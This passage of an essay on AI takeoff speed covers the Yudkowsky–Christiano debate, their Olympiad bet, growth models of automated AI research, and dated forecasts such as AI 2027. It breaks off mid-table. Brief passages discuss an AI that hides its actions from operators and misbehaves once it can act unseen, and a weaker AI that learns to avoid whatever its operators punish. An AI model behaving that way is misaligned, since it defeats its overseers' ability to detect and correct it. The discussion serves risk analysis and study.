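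Christiano thought AlphaGo improved so sharply on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory with a large budget had entered a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. Even so, he estimated that the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected the companies closest to transformative AI to have invested trillions of dollars between them, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer to find. Yudkowsky answered that money often goes to the wrong projects. The world was already spending heavily on vehicles when the Wright brothers built their airplane, but they had few competitors. He thought the decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype on the margins of a well-funded industry.

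MIRI summarised Christiano's view as being that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already contained essentially the right technology, and that developers only had to scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI. So far Christiano has been closer to right, since today's leading systems descend from GPT-3 and come from the most heavily funded part of the field, though they improved much faster than "decades" suggests.

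A related argument is that AI might improve suddenly once it passes a threshold of generality. People, unlike chimpanzees, can learn almost any subject given enough time, and an AI that passed the same threshold might suddenly be able to teach itself everything. Christiano answered that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get it early. The first general AI would then be weak, and would become strong gradually.

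Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but said it didn't establish what Christiano needed. A company with a weak general AI could give it a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in the argument guarantees several years between the exciting result and the dangerous one. This is a fair criticism of the whole essay, because knowing that a worse version comes first doesn't tell us whether the better one follows in five days or five years.

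### How often technologies jump

Christiano gave few historical examples of his own. Alexander points readers to Katja Grace, whose team at AI Impacts had looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends, such as the size of the largest ship, the longest bridge span and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The team found many of its cases by asking people to suggest technologies that might have jumped. It called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate.

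By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly qualified, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the first atomic bombs. Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon even in trends that people suspected of containing one, and they are probably rarer across all technologies.

Whether the atomic bomb counts as a sudden jump also depends on the measure. It released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but Grace's team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, so power per dollar may be the fairer test of it, but energy per kilogram also mattered because it let a single aircraft destroy a city.

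These cases are useful evidence about whether one discovery will lift AI far above its trend. They are much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because ships do not design later ships. They also don't show how steep a smooth rise might be.

### Self-improvement without a jump

On recursive self-improvement, Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by citing Fermi's nuclear pile, in which a tiny change turned a fading chain reaction into a growing one. He thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

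In the live debate, Christiano explained why he expected something closer to a year. He argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much to progress as they do, so at that point AI-driven progress can't be vastly faster than human-driven progress. If an AI could double its own ability in ten seconds, an earlier, weaker AI that needed a month would already have overtaken the humans.

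As a simple model, suppose people alone would double AI's ability every year. The AI's own contribution starts at a sixteenth of theirs and doubles each time its ability doubles.

| AI's contribution compared with people's | Time for ability to double |
|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 11 months |
| One-quarter | 10 months |
| Equal | 6 months |
| 4 times | 10 weeks |
| 16 times | 3 weeks |

The AI takes a little over three years to contribute as much to research as people do, and then about 14 months to contribute sixteen times as much. Progress doesn't jump when the AI matches people, but it keeps accelerating. If AI instead contributes nothing until it reaches some threshold, and then contributes sixteen times as much as people, the doubling time falls from a year to three weeks at once. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can do a small but useful share of research.

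Alexander thought it could. Interns do much of the work in some laboratories, even though they still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. He also found the comparison with fission confusing. A pile constantly loses neutrons, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has already made. It could still run out of new ones, but that depends on returns to research, not on a critical threshold.

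Christiano did think a hard takeoff was very likely in one scenario, in which people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not, while its abilities kept improving, and then suddenly started using it. The acceleration that would otherwise have been spread over years would then happen all at once.

### Smooth in which measure?

More broadly, Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 changes the world completely. IQ follows a smooth curve throughout, but nobody knew beforehand that it was the curve to watch.

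Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. In a discussion that Alexander quotes, Matthew Barnett noted that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on one perplexity test. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that nobody could have used the trend to predict which score would make a model useful. GPT-3 had acquired abilities that nobody had forecast from its perplexity. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game in which someone points to a smooth line and then promises that quite different things will also be smooth.

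Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast which jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, or how it would score on any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to suggest a measure that would jump. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can tell from a smooth test score when a dangerous ability will appear. But Yudkowsky's own view has the same difficulty, because nobody can predict that the measures that matter will jump without knowing which ones they are.

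He did give two reasons why smooth progress in ability might produce sudden effects. The first was regulation, which took up much of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano because Yudkowsky believed that rules and bureaucracy hold back the economy more than a lack of cleverness does. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but that getting permission to sell it took years. AI might therefore do little for economic growth until it was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

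The second reason is deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it misbehaving, but an AI that can hide everything does not. A small gain in ability could then cause a complete change in behaviour.

### Looking for something to bet on

Both men wanted predictions that would distinguish between their views before it was too late. They found several differences but had trouble turning them into bets.

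| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economic growth | Very likely at least 10% in some year before any catastrophe | Around 5% a year until a sudden end |
| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars, well before the most dangerous systems | Probably far less, because regulation limits profits |
| AI that writes code | Value climbs smoothly, perhaps doubling each year | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead in two |
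| The first AI able to end the world | A close relative of products that already earn huge sums | Possibly a prototype with no profitable predecessor |

The main obstacle to a bet was that Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction would come true only at the end of the world, and until then events could look just as Christiano expected. Christiano put the chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%, and offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky could win early only if the world was so close to ending that there was no time left for four such years, and by then the winnings would be worthless.

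Yudkowsky's forecasts for the near future were also very broad. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept describing gradualists as surprised by events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 but would not say what should surprise them next. Yudkowsky answered that his confident beliefs were about what happens after AI clearly surpasses human ability. He called the period before that "turbulence" and expected it to be weird.

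Christiano later suggested a way to score the fast-takeoff view. Suppose it gives equal probability to each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion as the annual revenue general AI systems will reach before takeoff. When revenue passes $1 billion, a third of that probability is ruled out, and when it passes $100 billion, two-thirds is. The gradual view predicted both milestones, so the odds should shift towards it by a factor of 1.5 at the first and 3 in total by the second. The obvious reply is that someone can expect a fast takeoff from a new kind of AI and have no opinion about how much the present kind will earn. Christiano responded by asking where, in that case, the earnings would level off, and why there.

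Christiano wrongly expected competitors to erode Nvidia's margin on AI chips, which he thought it was selling at ten times their cost. Nvidia's lead lasted, and the AI boom made it the most valuable company in the world. Christiano's view of takeoff also relies on competition to stop anyone from staying far ahead, though this failed forecast doesn't refute it.

Onlookers moved slightly towards Yudkowsky's view after the debate. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that Christiano's doubling test would be met, about four percentage points lower than before. In a small survey of readers, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (complete agreement with Christiano) to 9 (complete agreement with Yudkowsky).

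### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 they finally found a question on which their numbers differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms:

- An AI wins a gold medal at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Developers must have built it before that year's contest. Christiano gave this a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%.
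- An AI solves the hardest problem under the same conditions. Christiano gave this less than 4%. He fixed a rule for choosing the problem in advance: normally the sixth, but the third if the sixth was on geometry, or if the sixth was on algebra and the third on combinatorics.

Christiano had raised his estimates after looking at past papers. He realised that some years have easy problems and that an AI would get four attempts. A silver or bronze medal would not have surprised him.

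Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because his forecast had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano's had. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, a gain of only about 10%. One commenter thought even this gave far too much weight to two quick guesses, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

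In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini read that year's problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced that its model had solved the same five problems. A sceptical reader of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* noted that the company had apparently awarded the medal to itself, but Google's result was enough to settle the bet, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

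His other forecast held. Under his rule, the sixth problem counted as the hardest in 2025, and neither company's system solved it.

Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and people's decisions than on slow, smooth scaling. That update more than doubles the odds, which seems too large. In the same post he explained that few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so there was no trend to break. On the gradual view, new investment in a neglected field should produce large gains.

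Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five problems the systems solved at 25 or less, and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easier problems. In 2024, DeepMind's system had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 an earlier version of Gemini solved one rated 30. The new achievement was reliability, since the models had one attempt at each problem and left no gaps in five proofs.

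Yudkowsky deserves credit for expecting faster progress in mathematics. But AI took a year to go from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, through systems whose improvement anyone could follow, and a fast takeoff would not look like that.

### What the gradual view meant for safety

A gradual takeoff leaves time to learn from weaker systems, but it also lets more groups build powerful ones. Alexander explains how this changes safety researchers' priorities. In a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first superintelligent AI decides what happens next, so the most useful work is technical and the most important audience is a small group of developers. In a gradual takeoff, no single group is in charge, so influencing laws and company policies matters more and finishing a complete theory in advance matters less.

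Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, found a gradual takeoff more frightening in some ways than a fast one. Fairly stupid AI systems might cause a catastrophe before self-improvement became important. If people prevented that, they would still have to deal with superintelligence, in a world that had changed too much for their earlier plans to work.

In a gradual takeoff, Christiano wrote, extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and probably everyone would be alarmed. On this view, early signs would replace some of the work that Yudkowsky thought researchers had to do in advance.

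Yudkowsky doubted that people would read the warning signs correctly. He thought that before an AI learns to deceive its operators competently, a weaker one will learn to avoid whatever they punish. He expected most operators to be pleased with this behavior, when they should worry about what the system would do once it could act unseen.

He doubted their response as well. He argued that Covid had been a smooth and fairly predictable process and had alarmed almost everyone, yet regulators had kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once most of their own people had doses. He thought Christiano's followers were imagining a public that would react to danger as they would. He added that this was not an argument about takeoff speed, since governments could also waste the warning years of a slow takeoff.

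## 2021 to 2026: growth models of automated AI research

In 2013 Yudkowsky invited economists to help work out how much an AI would gain from each round of improving itself. Since 2021 a small group of economists and AI researchers has taken up the question, using equations economists first wrote for technology in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on when automation could make economic growth accelerate, and to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson.

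Davidson's model centred on computing power, with AI taking over tasks gradually. Most later models are simpler. They start when AI can do all AI research, hold the supply of chips fixed, and project whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### An equation for the growth of ideas

Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

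*A* is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The other two symbols describe obstacles:

- λ (lambda) measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number makes progress only 68% faster.
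- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time the software is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the original percentage rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and only a growing workforce can keep the pace steady.

Automation changes this, because better software then enlarges the workforce. If AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers is therefore *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power that runs them. Putting this in place of *L* gives:

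d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, but longer if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research.

Papers on this subject use *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both equal one when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but otherwise their values usually differ.

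### Two cases

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. In the first case below, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. In the second, β is the same but λ is 0.4, which means worse crowding.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (λ/β) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Exponent (1+λ−β) | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.84 times as long | 1.07 times as long |
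| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5 to 6 weeks | 11 months |
| First ten doublings together | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| All later doublings | Over within 3.1 years of the start | Never end |

In the first case, the infinite series of doublings takes about 6.3 times as long as the first doubling. Solomonoff's halving example is a more extreme version, with λ at 1 and β at 0. In the second case, progress slows even though machines design better machines, which is a counterexample to Good's view that an explosion would unquestionably follow once they could.

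The transition could still be fast with returns below one, because automation would also enlarge the workforce overnight, perhaps a thousandfold on the estimate by Chan and colleagues. If λ is 0.4 and nothing else holds the research back, this would make progress about 16 times faster. The pace would then halve with every ten doublings of software efficiency. It would return to its old level only after about forty doublings, when the software would be a trillion times as efficient, and physical limits would probably stop progress long before then. The size of the initial jump can matter more for the first few years than returns to research effort, which determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

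Ord adds that *A* measures efficiency, so these equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making the next system smarter.

### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio from two growth rates. If software efficiency and the research workforce have both grown at steady rates, workforce growth must have been just enough to offset the rising difficulty. That ratio, the returns to research effort, then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the workforce. For instance, if efficiency doubled twice while the workforce doubled once, the returns are two.

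Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several such estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson produced one for Forethought in 2025, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden produced another that year. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at separate fields of AI in 2025.

| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
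|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in different domains | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

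Ho and Whitfill's central values for three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, and most of the values in the table are above one, but only their range for language models lies entirely above one. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but does not establish it, and several features of the data could change this conclusion.

The size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a company can run its AI systems, but most of the estimates use how efficiently it can train them. Nobody knows whether the returns are the same for both. Most estimates also leave out what developers gain after the main training run, for example by giving a model better tools, and including those gains would raise the estimated returns. The count of researchers is rough too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas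 helped.

The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only when a developer has a great deal of computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. As Tadepalli reports, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. That factor amounts to about 9% a year. If researchers could count on only that much once the supply of chips stopped growing, returns would be around 0.1, far too low for software alone to drive an explosion.

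Cunningham and colleagues give a reason not to go that far. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because their supply of chips kept growing. A company with a fixed supply, or an AI told to improve itself on one, would look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. Past data can't show how much such a search would find.

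Estimates of efficiency growth differ greatly even before anyone divides them by the number of researchers. Gundlach's estimate is 9% a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold a year for the main stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean after full automation. Their calculation has four steps:

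1. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is more than 300 times as efficient.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, all this takes about 17 months.

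By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if returns stayed at the same level throughout and no other bottleneck appeared.

The λ of 1.40 in the first step is odd. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most one, because twice as many researchers should not make progress more than twice as fast. A value above one would mean that adding researchers makes each one more productive. The ratio λ/β could still be about right, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

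The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate gain from the sudden growth of the workforce. "About 1.5 years" is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly moderate returns compound.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another assumption of the standard models, that one value of λ holds for any number of researchers. This assumption lets research be divided into simultaneous tasks without limit. If λ is 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress over 30,000 times as fast. But some problems have to be solved in order, and past data come from workforces that grew far less than a millionfold. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but on weaker evidence than the usual estimates suggest.

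### Computing power for experiments

The equation includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. If millions of AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, most may spend their time waiting.

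How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally at first, and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
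| 0 (every idea needs a fixed amount of testing) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | About 270 times |

Below one, there is a ceiling on what any number of researchers can achieve. Above one, there is no ceiling.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative price of staff and computing power. Their analysis starts from the point at which AI can fully replace human researchers. Whitfill has explained that they were asking "what happens next?", and that the analysis does not settle how much AI could speed up research before then.

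The answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues write that the data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs but also raise the effective size of the training run it has to imitate, so the company can run no more experiments than before. If small experiments are enough, the bottleneck is much weaker. Tadepalli says the resulting estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

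Developers already predict a large model's performance by training much smaller ones and extending the trend, and automated researchers might get better at this. But the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied mostly showed their value at large scale, so a small test could have missed them. The possible need for large experiments seems to be the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion, because it would apply even if AI became excellent at all the thinking involved in research.

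Companies could settle much of the question. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Full automation is a strong assumption. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back overall progress. Häggström's argument about word processors implied a speedup of at most tenfold when people still do a tenth of the work.

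That limit assumes a project needs every task in fixed proportion. If the proportions can vary somewhat, the limit is much higher. In Tadepalli's model, human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, and abundant AI work partly makes up for what they leave undone. With the flexibility Tadepalli assumes, AI that does 90% of the tasks could in principle raise research output more than 300-fold, but only with unlimited computing power to run it.

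Tadepalli built the model because the standard equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The new model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a company gets from its chips. An explosion requires returns above one for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks.

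To estimate capability, Tadepalli used the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power.

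The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above one in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also leaves out AI with better judgement than any human researcher, which might make an explosion more likely.

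The more useful finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. The high figure for capability is more doubtful than Tadepalli's range suggests, because it depends on 96 test tasks being a fair sample of AI research. That research also includes choosing a direction for the next two years, and METR's tests have no task like that.

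### Data and long training runs

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having a model attempt problems, checking its attempts by computer, and training it on those that succeed.

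AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it less well, because testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment. Data may therefore limit what AI becomes good at more than its ability to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms and at other tasks that a computer can check, while its effect on the rest of the economy lags.

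Long training runs are harder to avoid, though a company can repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or use better algorithms to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method can reduce the need for long runs.

### How strong the loop is now

Most estimates describe a world in which AI has already taken over. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

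- The returns to research effort. They use a value of one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- How much abilities improve when software gets more efficient. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
- How much research effort rises when AI gets more able. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

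Each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% to pass the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so AI would have had to make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive over that period. Even if the researchers' own estimate of a fourfold increase is right, the gain would be only 9% per point.

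Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they expect the gain per point to keep rising, because improving a chatbot that can barely write code adds little to research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

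An acceleration could also start and then run out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and further gains save little more. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed.

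Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the apples they can reach. A later METR test fits this comparison. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The test used the agents of mid-2026, and better agents will find improvements that these could not. The question of returns is again whether they will find enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

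### Several loops at once

Software is only one of the technologies behind AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.

A network of research fields can accelerate even when none of them would alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Growth in either field alone would slow down, since 0.8 is less than one. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

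In one simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn the result, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. The mechanism needs little automation outside software in this simulation, but nobody has yet measured whether AI is taking over tasks fast enough across the economy.

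Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would sustain an acceleration: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The loops with higher odds are also slower, because new factories take years to build. If the software loop fails, an intelligence explosion could therefore still happen, but later and more gradually.

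### Growth without an asymptote

In the first worked case, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.1 years, so its curve on a graph approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Nobody in the field expects anything to become infinite, but many papers treat growth towards an asymptote as the same thing as growth that is faster than exponential. In August 2026 Ord showed that once a model includes the generation time, growth can be faster than exponential without approaching an asymptote.

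The standard equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. Ord's model instead moves in steps. Each trip round the loop takes a certain time and adds a certain amount to the AI's ability. The theorem is that ability grows without limit before some fixed date if, and only if, two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many trips.
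2. The gains add up to infinity.

The first condition is the hard one to meet. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on fail it, as in the example based on Moravec's equations, and no asymptote appears even if each generation multiplies ability by an astronomically larger factor than the last. If generation times shrink only slightly faster, with the *n*th generation taking 1/*n*^1.01, the total time is finite. Ability then becomes infinite by a fixed date, even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

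Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that manages its tools, but it would soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improved. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. However short the minimum is, only a finite number of generations fit into a finite time. Faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is therefore the ordinary case in Ord's model, though it is impossible in the standard equation.

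Suppose that in the first worked case, where λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, improvements take effect in steps, once every three months. After three years, efficiency has risen about 180-fold, compared with more than 200,000-fold without steps. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but a thousandfold gain still arrives after about three and a half years instead of 2.6. With yearly steps, it takes about six years. Any minimum generation time therefore prevents infinite growth, but only a long one does much to slow the growth that people would live through.

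Ord sketches a possible alternative in which progress begins at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth may settle at a much faster exponential rate until the technology approaches some limit and levels off. That limit could be the best possible use of silicon chips or of neural networks, well short of any limit on intelligence itself.

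This makes an explosion harder to recognise from early measurements. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would imply an asymptote ahead, but a curve without one fits those figures equally well. Returns above one are evidence that progress will keep accelerating, and returns below one are evidence against it. But both apply only to the range measured, and a small error near the threshold reverses the forecast. Ord recommends also tracking how long each cycle of self-improvement takes and how far companies could shorten it. A constant tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

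## 2024 to 2026: dated scenarios and the case against them

Researchers can use a growth model to estimate how automated research might accelerate, but not when AI will be good enough to take over the research. From 2024, a few forecasters tried to estimate both in dated scenarios. Critics could then dispute specific claims, and everyone could compare them with events.

### A decade of progress in one year

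In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. It argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a date he reached by extending trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate, so "effective compute", which combines the two, was growing about tenfold a year. Developers were also making models more useful in other ways, such as by letting them use tools. In four years these trends had led from GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner compared to a preschool child, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027.

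Companies would by then have enough chips to run millions of automated researchers. Aschenbrenner thought this could plausibly make progress ten times faster. He did not expect a millionfold increase in research effort to speed it up a millionfold, because the researchers would have to share computing power for their experiments. At the old rate, algorithms became about 100,000 times as efficient in a decade, so at ten times that rate they would make the same gain in a year.

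Anyone can check whether the trends in this forecast continued, but the tenfold speed-up was one person's judgement about how much the shortage of chips would matter. Scott Alexander later defended a similar judgement in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, arguing that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently and that algorithms accounted for about half of the progress since 2020. But the supply of chips was growing too, so the evidence from past algorithmic progress has the same weakness as the estimates of returns to research effort.

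### *AI 2027*, month by month

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar forecast into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo was another former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete story would give readers something definite to disagree with.

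AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario measures this effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What the company's best AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Writes code under careful supervision | 1.5 |
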